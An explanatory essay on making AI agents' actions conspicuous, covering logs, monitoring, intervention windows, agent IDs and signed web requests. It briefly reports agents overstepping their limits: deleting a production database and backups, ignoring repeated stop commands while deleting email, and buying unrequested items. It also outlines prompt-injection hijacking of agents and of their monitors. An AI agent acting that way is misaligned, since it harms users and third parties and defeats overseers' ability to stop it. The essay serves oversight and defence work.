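# Making the Actions of AI Agents Noticeable Before They Cause Harm

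## What makes an agent's action conspicuous

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or sending web requests, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Coding agents edit and run software, and browser agents fill in forms and place orders. The operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and can stop it, such as a company that hosts the agent for its customers or an individual who runs it on their own computer. A third party is anyone who neither runs nor uses the agent but is affected by its actions, such as the owner of a website it visits.

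Agents can surprise all of these people. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 publicly reported failures of AI systems, 242 of them in highly autonomous systems. In one case, a journalist asked a browser agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. In another, an agent trying out a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not put them back.

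A signal of an agent's activity is conspicuous if someone able to intervene is likely to notice and understand it without searching for it. Proposals to make this activity easier to notice include agent identifiers, cryptographically signed web requests, labels that mark an action as coming from AI, and logs. Another is an activity footprint, a trace that grows with the number and speed of an agent's actions. These signals differ in whom they reach and how soon.

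### Visibility

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to buy the supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Several of the remedies the paper suggests would make an agent's actions easier to see or trace. Users could get a ledger of the agent's actions, which would slow the agent down less than asking for approval each time. A second AI system could read the ledger for users, who may not have time to read it themselves. Each agent could also have a unique identifier, somewhat like a business registration, so that others can trace its actions to a responsible person.

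Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, developed this side of the problem. They define visibility as information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how, and they assess three ways to get more of it:

- An **agent identifier** shows the other side of an interaction that an agent is involved, and possibly which one. It could be a watermark on an image, or a header (a line of machine-readable information) on a web request.
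- **Real-time monitoring** checks an agent's activity as it happens, usually with software, so that the operator or a service that the agent uses can flag or block it.
- An **activity log** is a stored record of what went into and came out of the agent, which investigators can go through afterwards.

Monitoring does not require a log. For example, a filter in a messaging app can delete an abusive message at once without anyone keeping a copy of the chat. Some parties can also see much more than others. A company that hosts an agent can in principle see all of the agent's inputs and outputs, whereas a bank or a shop sees only the requests the agent sends it. Chan, in a blog post also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, points out that a third party might not know it is dealing with an agent.

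Visibility is different from explainability, which concerns whether anyone can understand why an AI system produced a particular output. An operator might know which agent deleted a folder, when, and for which user without knowing why, and usually does not need to know why to stop the deletions. The difference between visibility and conspicuousness matters more for preventing harm, since information can be available for months without anyone looking at it, or can arrive too late. Wang and colleagues describe a financial firm whose agent exported 45,000 customer records in response to a malicious request worded as routine administration. The firm's log showed the export only after the data had left.

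In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt gives reasons to expect gaps like this. Employers supervise their staff and review their performance, and shareholders rely on audits and reports. Kolt argues that such methods become very costly when agents work at superhuman speed and scale, and that they work poorly for actions nobody would have predicted. People delegate to agents partly to save work, so watching every step would defeat the purpose. He grants that agents have an advantage over human employees, because developers can make them record their activity in detail. But he argues that even good monitoring only identifies problems, and something else has to prevent them. Chan and colleagues similarly conclude that people harmed by agents may understand what is happening and still lack the power to intervene.

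### From signal to stop

A signal can prevent harm only if something emits it and it reaches someone who notices it and understands what it means. That person must then have the power to stop the agent, or the message must reach someone who does.

Cranor's 2008 paper *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* applies a similar chain to computer security. It adapts a model from the study of warnings to find out why people fail to act on security messages. People have to notice a message, keep paying attention to it, understand it, know what to do, and be capable of doing it. Cranor added capability to the older model because some security failures came from asking people to do things they could not do. She also distinguished active messages, which interrupt people, from passive ones, which are easy to ignore. The lock icon in a web browser is passive, and an eye-tracking study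 she cites found that most users did not try to look for it.

Recording an agent's action does not ensure that anyone notices it. Suppose an agent tidies a company's shared files overnight and logs the time, file name and account used for each deletion. It has misread its instructions and is deleting current contracts. The log is complete, but nobody opens it until an employee looks for a contract on Monday. EU law treats recording and oversight separately. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, while Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee them during use. A log can also leave out what a reader most needs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public documents about agents and found clear evidence of monitoring or traces in 37 of them. But a record that an agent called a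 service does not establish who authorised the call or whether anyone checked the result.

Another agent books appointments through a clinic's website. Every request carries a header that correctly identifies the sender as an AI agent, but the clinic's server ignores it. When the agent books forty slots by mistake, the receptionist sees what looks like a busy week. A signature would make the header harder to forge, but the receptionist still wouldn't see it. The header could be useful if the clinic's software acted on it, for instance by limiting how many slots one agent may hold. Such a limit would work even if nobody at the clinic noticed anything.

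A third agent orders stock for a warehouse. It has ordered the same pallet of paint eleven times. The staff on the loading bay can see the lorries queueing and know what is wrong, but only an administrator at head office may suspend the agent, and head office is closed. Wang and colleagues report a similar case at an Australian telecommunications firm, where a bot kept sending out technicians in error while staff tried to stop it. Having the authority to stop an agent may not be enough either. A director at Meta who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) watched her own agent delete her email. She repeatedly told it to stop, with no effect, and had to get to her computer to end the process. By then the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 messages.

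Third parties usually cannot switch an agent off. The owner of a website, for example, can only block the agent's requests to that site. Shavit and colleagues asked how outsiders could tell a user that an agent is causing harm, and suggested that the company hosting the agent and the owner of the chips it runs on should both be able to shut it down.

In the incident records, Wang and colleagues found 38 cases in which users could not tell what the system was doing, and 152 in which an error went unnoticed until it had affected later actions or other people. In 60 cases people could see the problem but had no real chance to stop it in time, and 54 of those 60 involved high autonomy. In another category of 42 cases, an attempt to stop the system or take over from it failed. One incident can count under several headings, and the collection reflects what the press and others reported, so these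 numbers do not establish which failure is most common in practice.

People sometimes stop agents. *The Law of Stop* (2026) found some kind of stop in 32% of 120 harmful incidents with agentic systems, compared with 18% of 883 incidents with non-agentic tools. But about two thirds of the agentic incidents had no stop, and a stop can also come after most of the damage.

### The intervention window

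How fast the chain has to work depends on the harm. The intervention window is the time between the first noticeable sign of a harmful course of action and the point at which nobody can prevent the harm any more. Where harm builds up at a steady rate, a simple formula gives the cost of delay:

damage before the stop = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to attend + time to decide + time to stop)

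Time to detect runs from the first harmful action until there is a signal of it, such as an alert. Time to attend runs from that signal until someone looks at it. Time to decide covers working out what is happening and choosing a response, and time to stop runs from that choice until the agent halts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar sequence (detect, understand, decide, intervene) and adds that the steps may overlap and that automatic limits can act before anyone understands the problem.

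A better detector may achieve little if its alerts go unread for long. In a hypothetical case, an agent is deleting 50 files a minute, and an alert goes off after 4 minutes. A member of staff reads it 20 minutes later, takes 3 minutes to decide what to do, and needs another 3 to shut the agent down. By then the agent has run for 30 minutes and deleted 1,500 files. An instant alert would have saved 200 of them, whereas reading the alert within 2 minutes would have saved 900.

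Staff may also have a deadline for stopping the agent. If the folder held only 1,000 files, the agent would delete the last one 20 minutes after the first, which is 16 minutes after the alert. Staff who need 26 minutes to shut the agent down after the alert would lose the whole folder.

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) also points out that two automated detectors can have the same accuracy even if one raises the alarm at step 4 of a 20-step task and the other at the final step, when the alarm is useful only for working out what went wrong. The paper measures the window for intervening in steps rather than minutes, which seems sensible because agents can vary greatly in how many actions they take per minute.

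The signals that people have proposed act on different parts of the delay:

| Signal | Delay it can shorten | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Deciding and stopping | Someone is already looking, and the identifier leads to the operator |
| Signed request | Deciding | The recipient's software checks the signature |
| Label | Deciding | A person sees the label while the agent is acting |
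| Activity log | Deciding | Someone reads the log while the agent is still running |
| Real-time monitoring | Detecting, or all four if the monitor can pause the agent | The monitor can recognise the harm |
| Activity footprint | Detecting and attending | The harm involves unusual speed or volume |

Software can make detection quick. In tests of *AIR* (2026), a system that checks an agent's actions and tries to repair any damage, the checks took a small fraction of the agent's running time, while the repairs typically took about as long as the agent's own work. The 20-minute wait in the file example is harder to remove because someone has to be available and willing to look. One way around this is to let the monitor pause the agent. Chan and colleagues suggest pausing a flagged action until someone confirms that the user approved it, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud.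 But the monitor can fail too. Shavit and colleagues warned that a malicious input that hijacks an agent might also hijack an AI system that reads the same input to check on the agent.

Some harms happen too fast for people to respond. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and every volume-level backup in roughly nine seconds. No alert to a person would have helped, but a hold before the deletion might have. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies this idea to an agent whose code cannot go into use until it passes a review. The rate of harm in the formula is zero while people decide, so a slow review delays the work without adding to the damage. If a problem comes to light after the review, staff must stop the agent and also trace and withdraw everything it has contributed since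 the last clean check. Holds also take up people's attention. Shavit and colleagues pointed out that a user who has to approve many decisions must make each one quickly, with less chance to think about it.

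## Agent identifiers

A simple kind of agent identifier is already common on the web. Programs that request web pages usually send a User-Agent string, a line of text that identifies the program. OpenAI's software for fetching pages at a user's request uses the name ChatGPT-User. A website's owner can tell from that name which product is visiting, but not whom it is working for or which of the many copies running at that moment sent the request.

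Flanagan (2026) wrote *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* in December, after a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. She said that people working on login standards had not always distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it. She also asked what information a website needs when an agent hands part of its task to a sub-agent, another agent it has created. She thinks the answer depends on why anyone wants to identify the agent. Deciding who should pay for a mistaken booking requires different information than blocking malicious traffic, and some purposes may not require an identity at all.

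### What an identifier can name

Suppose the clinic that received forty mistaken bookings had software that read identifiers. Its options would depend on what the identifier named:

| The identifier names | What the clinic could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| A model or product | Block every agent of that kind, or look up its known weaknesses | Tell the faulty agent from all the others of the same kind |
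| A running instance (one agent working for one user) | Cancel that agent's bookings, block it, and quote its number in a complaint or a warning to other clinics | Recognise the same user's next agent, which will have a new number |
| A sub-agent | Block the part of the task that the sub-agent is doing | Trace the agent that created it, unless the identifier links to that agent |
| An operator | Complain to someone who can stop the agent | Say which of the operator's agents is at fault, unless it also has an instance number |
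| A user | Refuse further bookings from that person's agents, or take legal action | Know whether the person intended the bookings |

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all of the 30 prominent agents it surveyed rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, so a site that blocked one family would shut out many unrelated products. In an emergency, an operator's name is more useful than a model's name because the operator can switch the agent off. When people run agents on their own computers, however, the operator is also the user, so naming the operator identifies the user.

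An identifier can distinguish a user from others without giving their legal name. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, has a Hashed User ID that lets a site act on one account among those using a shared agent, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*.

None of these identifiers proves that the agent has permission to do what it is doing. Flanagan points out that knowing which software sent a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it. A site can check that someone has authorised an action without learning who that person is.

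### What an ID record would hold

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which for a chatbot is roughly one chat session. Two instances of the same system can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions, or because an attacker has hijacked one of them. The paper compares these IDs to aircraft tail numbers. A tail number identifies one particular Boeing 747 and can be used to look up its maintenance history.

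Each ID would have two parts. The first is an identifier, which in the simplest version is a number for the system followed by a number for the instance. The second is a set of attributes, meaning any information that might help someone deal with that instance. For a first version the authors suggest three attributes:

- a system card, which is the developer's description of the system and how it was tested
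- a database of past incidents involving the system
- the IDs of the instance's ancestors and descendants, meaning the instances that led to it and those that it led to.

The company running the agents could add these links automatically, since it can usually see a new instance start. A new chat would get a new ID. A reopened chat would keep its old ID, because its history still affects how the agent behaves. If a user asks for a different answer and then continues from both versions, each branch would get its own ID with a link to the original.

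Users could still break the chain by copying the text of one session into a new one by hand, which leaves no link between the two. The company could look for such copies by comparing a user's sessions, but the authors think such surveillance may be appropriate only where the stakes are high.

Not everyone would see the whole record. A website might receive the number and the system card, for example, while only the authorities could find out who the user was.

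*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explains why existing logins do not serve the same purpose as agent identifiers. Many services give software an OAuth token, a digital key that lets it use a person's account without their password. A hotel site can cancel a token if an agent misuses it. But the token works only with that service, so an airline with a complaint about the same agent cannot match its own token to the hotel's. Tokens also do not record whether one agent created another, so two sub-agents of the same agent look unrelated when they use different sites. If sub-agents share a token, they may look like one agent. Internet addresses are not a reliable substitute because they can change and several people can share one.

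The difference matters when an agent moves from one service to another. The 2024 paper describes a hypothetical faulty agent that spams one discussion forum after another. Each forum can cancel the agent's access but cannot stop it from joining the next. If the agent presented the same ID on every forum, its operator would receive several complaints about that ID and could shut the agent down.

### A booking fraud on five sites

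Chan and colleagues also point out that an agent could split a harmful task among sub-agents, each doing a part that looks innocent. Suppose a man wants to take deposits for a holiday flat he does not own. He gives the job to an agent, which creates five sub-agents and sends each to a different site.

| Site | What the sub-agent does | What staff see without linked IDs | What staff could do with linked IDs after a complaint |
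|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday rentals | Copies the photos of a real flat | A visitor looking at one listing | Warn the flat's real owner |
| Classified adverts | Offers the flat at a low price | A new advert | Remove the advert |
| Reviews | Praises the landlord | A few short reviews | Delete the reviews |
| Messaging | Answers questions from travellers | Conversations about a flat | Suspend the account and warn the travellers |
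| Payments | Collects deposits | Several deposits for one flat | Freeze the money and pass on the parent's number |

Eventually a traveller arrives at the flat, finds someone else living there and complains to the payment service. Without IDs, the service can only close the account that took the money. The advert, reviews and conversations remain, and the man can have his next victims pay into another account.

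Giving each sub-agent its own ID would not help much if the IDs were not linked. The payment service could warn the other sites about the sub-agent that collected the deposits, but those sites have never dealt with it, and their records contain the IDs of four other sub-agents.

With linked IDs, all five records also contain the parent agent's number. The payment service can send that number to the other sites, whose staff can search for it and find the advert, the reviews and the rest. The operator can stop the parent and all its sub-agents and look up whose account started them.

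This only works if someone complains and the sites keep the IDs they receive and share warnings. A family planning a holiday might have five linked sub-agents on the same five sites, so the links alone are not a sign of fraud. They are mainly useful after the first complaint, when they help people work out what is happening and stop it sooner.

The man might also avoid IDs by running the agents himself or by using a company that does not issue them. Chan and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which sub-agents from several companies make scam phone calls. They suggest that the telephone service could refuse to connect agents without IDs. They also concede that the police might be able to trace the callers through their internet addresses, in which case IDs would only speed up the investigation. That could still matter a lot while the calls continue.

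### How many agents identify themselves

The latest edition of the AI Agent Index, for 2025, was published in February 2026. It describes 30 agents as of 31 December 2025: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 tools that businesses use to build and run agents. Staufer and colleagues chose them from 95 candidates, keeping general-purpose products that were open to the public and had many users or an important developer. Seven of the authors then filled in 45 fields of information about each agent.

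For 21 of the 30 agents, no documentation was found of the agent disclosing by default that it is an AI. Seven publish a stable User-Agent string and a list of the internet addresses they use, so that websites can check where a request came from. Six use a string like that of the Chrome browser and connect from home or local addresses, which makes them look like human visitors. Only one, ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests cryptographically.

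These figures describe what developers say about their agents. The researchers read public documents and looked at the products, but they did not test how the agents identify themselves to websites, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their documentation suggests. The researchers invited every developer to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. The sample excludes specialised agents and those that companies use only internally.

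At least one entry in the Index seems to be out of date. It says that Anthropic did not publish fixed addresses for its web agents, but in November 2026 Chen, Chen and Karray (*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, 2026) used an Anthropic page fetcher whose address was on a list the company had published.

Some developers dispute that their agents should follow the rules for bots. Perplexity, which makes the browser agent Comet, argues that an AI assistant fetching pages for a user works just like a human assistant. Amazon has threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

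Anonymity also has a practical advantage, since an agent that identifies itself as an AI may get less done than one that claims to be a browser. Chen and colleagues requested pages from the 10,000 most popular websites, changing only the name their software gave. When the name was ChatGPT-User, 21% of sites refused a request that they accepted from Chrome, and another 5% sent a different page. Only 5.7% of sites refused an unknown research bot.

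However, the researchers' software was not ChatGPT-User, and some sites may have blocked it as a suspected impostor. Anthropic's real fetcher received 77% of the pages that had been refused to an imitation of it. Websites seem to penalise an agent for its name mainly when they cannot verify that name, so a small developer's honest agent can still be refused if nobody recognises its addresses.

An agent that doesn't identify itself may still be recognisable by its behaviour. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven browser agents with 56 students as they booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a test website. Software trained on their typing, scrolling and mouse movements could tell the agents from the students, and from one another, with almost no errors. For example, three of the agents pasted text instead of typing it, and another left only about a thousandth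 of a second between keystrokes. The tools most sites use may not be able to make these distinctions. Cloudflare's bot detection caught one of the seven agents, and in the University of Cambridge's article about the Index, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says that website operators can no longer distinguish human visitors, legitimate agents and bots that copy content.

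The test covered few agents and tasks, and developers could make their agents behave more like people. Even a perfect detector of this kind would identify only the product that is visiting, not its instance number or parent agent.

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, advises them to check any evidence an agent presents of who runs it and what its user has allowed. It also advises them to limit important actions directly, for instance with a spending cap or a fresh request for confirmation, because some agents will look exactly like a logged-in customer.

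### Privacy, theft and targeting

Flanagan is mainly concerned that identifying agents will expose the people who use them. An agent's requests can reveal more than a list of visited websites would, because they can show what someone is trying to achieve and under what constraints. She gives the example of a traveller who needs a flight that suits a medical condition, fits a budget and gets them to a job interview they are keeping secret from their employer. No single company needs to know all this, but companies that could recognise the same agent might piece it together.

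An ID does not have to contain the user's name. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when necessary, much as internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. This would help but would not hide the agent's pattern of activity. The 2024 paper acknowledges that the times and details of an agent's actions could be enough to identify someone, and that companies could follow an ID from site to site as they already do with cookies. Hackers might also steal the list that connects IDs to user accounts, or a government might demand it.

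This conflict is hard to avoid entirely, because the five sites can use the same parent number to link the parts of a fraud or an honest person's errands. A compromise would be to give every site a different number and let only the operator see which numbers belong together. In the holiday flat case, the payment service would report its number to the operator, who would find the other sub-agents and alert the other sites. Honest users would have more privacy, but the fraud would continue until the operator responded.

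IDs can also be forged, stolen or lent. An attacker's agent could use someone else's ID to send spam or break into computers, and the victim might not have the expertise to prove that the system was wrong. Chan and colleagues reply that digital signatures can make forgery harder, that everyone who relies on an ID should be able to find out if it has been compromised, and that investigators should not treat it as conclusive evidence. But signatures do not help if a malicious web page hijacks an agent, because the agent will still present its own valid ID.

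People could also use IDs to choose whom to attack. The 2025 paper describes an attacker who obtains records of an agent's activity, works out that its user is worth robbing, and plants malicious instructions on a website that the agent often visits. Advertisers and political campaigns could try to influence particular users through their agents in a similar way. In their experiment, Chen and colleagues found that websites often refused agents that gave a product name, but rarely served content written only for agents. They did not test IDs that single out one person's agent, which would allow much more precise targeting.

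Limiting who can see an ID and how long anyone keeps it would reduce this risk, but Chan and colleagues leave open how best to prevent such abuse. Neither their paper nor the 2024 paper supports using IDs everywhere. The earlier paper recommends limited experiments in settings where agents can do the most damage, such as large payments and contact with people. Services could slow down agents that have no ID instead of shutting them out. People who run their own agents would also need an easy way to get an ID, and the paper suggests copying Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues the certificates websites use for secure connections.

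## Signed web requests

A signed request is a web request with a cryptographic signature that shows which key holder sent it. Several companies want agents to sign their requests because websites can't rely on the older ways to identify a bot, by its User-Agent string or its IP address (the number that identifies a connection to the internet).

Any program can send any User-Agent string. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft standard for signing requests, points out that even an honest agent may present itself as an ordinary browser so that pages display properly. IP addresses are harder to fake, but they often reveal little about who is using them. Many operators rent computers from a cloud company, which lists the addresses as its own. The operators then list the same addresses as belonging to their agents, and a website has little evidence that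 this second list is right. Operators can buy their own addresses, but this is slow and expensive, and the addresses may have a bad reputation from earlier use.

An operator could instead agree on a password with each website. This might work for a few partners, but not for an agent that may visit any site on the web. Every site that holds the password could also leak it.

### How Web Bot Auth works

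Web Bot Auth is a method that a working group of the same name is standardising at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, an existing standard for signing parts of a web request. It uses a pair of keys, which are very long numbers. The operator signs with the private key and keeps it secret. Anyone can use the public key to check those signatures, but not to make new ones.

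1. The operator creates the two keys and publishes the public one in a file, the key directory, at a fixed address on its own website.
2. When the agent sends a request, its software signs certain parts of it with the private key.
3. The agent sends the request together with the signature, a list of the signed parts and the address of the key directory.
4. The website fetches the public key from that address, unless it already has a recent copy. It then checks that the signature matches the request and has not expired.

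The agent chooses which address to send, so the address does not prove the agent's identity until the website has checked it. An impostor could send OpenAI's address, but the check would fail because OpenAI's directory would not contain the impostor's key.

The website must also record which address each key came from. Otherwise an attacker could publish a key at their own address, wait for the website to store it, and then use it to sign a request that gives OpenAI's address. OpenAI could not detect this, because the website would already have the key and would never check OpenAI's directory.

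Sometimes a website cannot complete the check, for instance because the operator's directory is offline. Meunier and Major recommend keeping this result separate from a failed check. An outage can affect all of an operator's agents at once and is not evidence that any of them is malicious.

### An order for paint

Suppose the warehouse agent that kept ordering the same pallet of paint belongs to a company that runs agents for many customers and owns the domain shopper.example. At 10:00 on 1 December 2026 the agent sends an order to a paint shop. The request might contain the following:

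| Part of the request | Value | What the shop's software uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Method and path | POST, /orders | Recognising that the agent wants to place an order |
| Body | One pallet of white paint | Filling the order |
| Content-Digest | A short code computed from the body | Checking that nobody has changed the order |
| Signature-Agent | shopper.example | Finding the key directory |
| Signature-Input: signed parts | Method, shop's domain, path, Content-Digest, Signature-Agent | Knowing which parts the signature protects |
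| Signature-Input: created | 1796119200 | Reading when the agent signed (in seconds since the start of 1970) |
| Signature-Input: expires | 1796119260 | Rejecting the signature after one minute |
| Signature-Input: keyid | A code computed from the public key | Picking the right key from the directory |
| Signature-Input: tag | web-bot-auth | Recognising what the signature is for |
| Signature | A long string of characters | Checking all of the signed information with the public key |

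If someone changed the order from one pallet to fifty in transit, the digest would no longer match the order. If they also replaced the digest, the signature would no longer match the new digest.

The draft requires much less than this. Besides the details in Signature-Input, an agent only has to sign the directory's address and either the website's domain or the full address of the page. If the agent signs only the domain, the signature will work for any request to that website until it expires. Someone who got hold of a signed request for the shop's home page could attach its signature to an order for fifty pallets, and the order would pass the check.

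Meunier and Major explain that most automated requests only fetch pages, and that a compulsory digest would force every agent to prepare the whole request body before sending any of it. Their reasoning seems sound for a search engine, but the body is often the most important part of a request from an agent that buys things.

The fuller signature in the example still would not stop someone from sending an exact copy of the order within the same minute. To prevent that, the shop could ask for a nonce, a value that an agent may use only once, and refuse any repeats. The draft allows this but does not require it. It recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, which is a long time for an order.

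### What a valid signature proves

If the check succeeds, the shop knows that someone with a key published at shopper.example signed those parts of the request. It can also recognise later requests from the same address, even after the operator replaces its keys. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the request is authorised.

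The agent could order the same pallet eleven times by mistake, and all eleven orders would have valid signatures. An order that a thief signed with a stolen key would also have a valid signature. A fraudster can also register a domain, publish a key there and sign everything correctly. If the shop blocks that domain, the fraudster can move to another. The draft protocol is not designed to prevent this, because it is meant for honest operators that want websites to recognise them.

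Browserbase, which runs cloud browsers for AI applications, announced that Web Bot Auth would let it "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents, and compared the system to a passport. The signature itself would show only that a request came from someone with Browserbase's key, though Browserbase could also check its customers carefully, and a website might decide to trust those checks.

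A signature also does not prove that the user consented. In the draft's example, a woman's agent fetches a page through a remote browser, and both the agent and the browser sign the request. The two signatures show that the browser forwarded a request bearing the agent's signature, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it, let alone that the woman had agreed to what they were doing.

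Signatures usually identify an operator or a product rather than one running agent. The draft recommends separate keys for agents that an operator wants to tell apart, but it warns that a key tied to one person would let websites track them. An operator could also add an instance number, or even a statement of what the agent intends to do, to each request and sign it. The signature would show that nobody had altered the statement, but not that it was true.

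### Who sees the result

The shop's staff would normally see only an order for paint. The shop's own server might not check the signature either. Many websites sit behind a proxy, a service that receives requests first and passes them on, and the draft lets the proxy check signatures for all the sites it serves. The shop then depends on the proxy to pass on the result.

The shop could make the signature easier to notice by showing "ordered by an AI agent from shopper.example" beside each order. It could also hold repeat orders until someone confirms them with the customer, which would have stopped ten of the eleven pallets. The hold would work without signatures, since the shop can compare orders regardless of who sends them. The signature would mainly help staff work out whom to contact once they noticed the problem.

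Cloudflare's traffic filter works as a proxy. Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) introduced tools in November that show customers more about the agents visiting their sites. The tools include a list of personal agents and the number of requests from each, according to AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026), a summary of the announcement. Staff can select an agent to see which pages it has requested. This is much easier than searching raw logs, but someone still has to open the dashboard. A site can also set a rule that blocks a particular agent.

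### The Signature Agent Card

A domain name may not be enough for staff who need to reach an operator quickly. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (2026), by Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier of Cloudflare and Amazon, proposes that each operator publish a Signature Agent Card, a short machine-readable file that describes its agent.

The card can give the agent's name, a contact address, why it collects data and which pages it usually requests. It can also state whether the agent acts at a user's request or explores the web by itself. Nearly all the fields are optional. The operator fills them in, so the card contains unverified claims.

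One field, rate-expectation, shows how many requests a website should expect from the agent. The example card gives an average of 10 requests per second and a maximum of 100. A shop that received 400 requests per second from that agent would have good reason to think something was wrong, and could find on the card where to complain. Software could compare the actual rate with the expected one and alert the staff, or slow the agent down.

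The draft does not yet set a format for this field. Its other examples include "Spikes during reindexing", which software could not easily compare with a count of requests. The draft also does not specify whether the figure covers one website or all of them, and an operator could declare a very high number.

Even with an accurate figure, a website would not catch every mistake. An agent that mistakenly places eleven orders for paint in a day, or makes forty bookings at a clinic, stays far below 10 requests per second. The field is better suited to finding agents that overload a website than agents that do the wrong thing at an ordinary speed.

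### One account behind a shared agent

Suppose 300 of the paint shop's customers use agents from shopper.example, and one of those customers is paying with stolen cards. All 300 agents sign their requests with the operator's key. If the shop can identify the agents only by that signature, it must block all of them or none.

The shop could instead block the customer's account. Cloudflare's Hashed User ID is meant to help with this, and it does not depend on Web Bot Auth. Lee explains in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* that Cloudflare uses a cryptographic function to turn the username someone enters on a website into a code. The same username always produces the same code on that website. Cloudflare says it does not log or store the username itself.

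Staff can use the code to see which accounts are most active, or to find one that has logged in from several countries in a day. They can then block that account without affecting the other 299 customers. AiSeek reports that the new tools also show which agents have acted for each account. That could help staff notice when an unfamiliar agent starts using an old customer's account, which might mean someone has stolen the password.

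The code is different on every website, so companies cannot use it to track a person across the web. For the same reason, it would not have helped the five sites in the holiday flat fraud connect their records. A shop that lets people order without logging in would also have no username to convert into a code. A blocked customer can open a new account, although Lee argues that creating believable accounts takes much more effort than changing IP addresses.

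Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection* documentation describes the Hashed User ID as an optional feature in early access for business customers that pay for Cloudflare's bot management, so the paint shop might well not have it.

### Who signs and who checks

The IETF set up the Web Bot Auth group in October 2025. According to the group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, it planned to send its main specifications to the body that approves IETF standards by April 2026. It missed that date. The IETF's history of Meunier and Major's draft shows that the group accepted it as a working document only on 1 September 2026 and had not yet sent it for approval by then, so the details may still change. The Signature Agent Card is further behind, since in June it was still a proposal by its three authors rather than a group document.

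OpenAI already uses signatures with ChatGPT Agent, and Browserbase has announced support for them. Meunier and Major mention that some senders still use an older form of the Signature-Agent header. On the receiving side, Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* describes how Cloudflare combines signatures with its other methods of judging bots. Cloudflare's customers can then decide whether to let signed requests through or challenge them.

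Most web requests are still unsigned, and according to the draft, a missing signature is not evidence that a sender is automated, human or trying to hide.

The working group has also excluded the important question of whom an agent works for. Its charter covers authentication of the agent but not of its user. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) proposes to work with other companies, through a coalition for "Trusted Agent Delegation", on open standards that let an agent prove who it is and whom it works for. Rijo noted that Cloudflare had not named the coalition's members.

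### Gatekeepers

Critics worry that signatures will give a few large companies control over who may run bots on the web. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made this argument in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (2026). It supports protecting websites from bots that overload them, but warns that reliable identification would also make it easier to block competitors, dissidents or anyone who has not paid. Websites that admitted only approved bots could charge for approval, which researchers, archivists and small companies might not be able to afford.

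There is some basis for this concern. At an IETF meeting before the group existed, Cloudflare's slides listed simple payment for content among the possible uses of signatures. Cloudflare also keeps lists of "Verified Bots" and "Signed Agents". Agent Community reports that operators must apply to join, meet Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic, and that Cloudflare removes those that become inactive. A new or rarely used agent could therefore fail to qualify even if it is honest and signs every request.

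Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare’s troubling shift from guardian to gatekeeper* makes a related complaint about the company's list of AI bots to block. Individual websites have long been able to block bots, but Cloudflare serves so many sites that one decision can block a bot from much of the web. Cloudflare also sells AI products, which could give it a conflict of interest. McKenna (2025), who runs the web data company Sequentum, presented a commercial version of the objection to the working group in *Mission-Critical Web Data Use Cases & Web Bot Auth Implications*. She argued that business and public decisions depend on data that bots collect.

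The main reply is that the protocol does not need a gatekeeper. Any operator with a website can publish a key, and any website can check it without asking Cloudflare or anyone else. The proposal for Signature Agent Cards likewise lets anyone publish a list of agents. Signatures could also help small operators, which can publish a key much more easily than they can buy a block of IP addresses. Chen and colleagues found that websites often refuse agents whose names they cannot verify, so an easy way to verify names might let honest agents in more often.

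The group's charter also tells it to avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and to address the effects on the web's openness. An earlier version, the *DRAFT Charter*, said more firmly that the design should not introduce any new "choke points".

This reply is convincing about the protocol but does not settle how companies will use it. Meunier and Major leave each website to decide how to treat signed and unsigned requests, and many small websites will probably accept whatever their proxy provider recommends. Cloudflare could block bots before signatures existed, so its power does not come from the standard. But signatures make a list of approved agents easier to enforce, because outsiders cannot impersonate the agents on it. Whether small operators benefit will depend largely on whether websites treat their requests fairly on the basis of a valid signature alone or also require a place on a large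 company's list.

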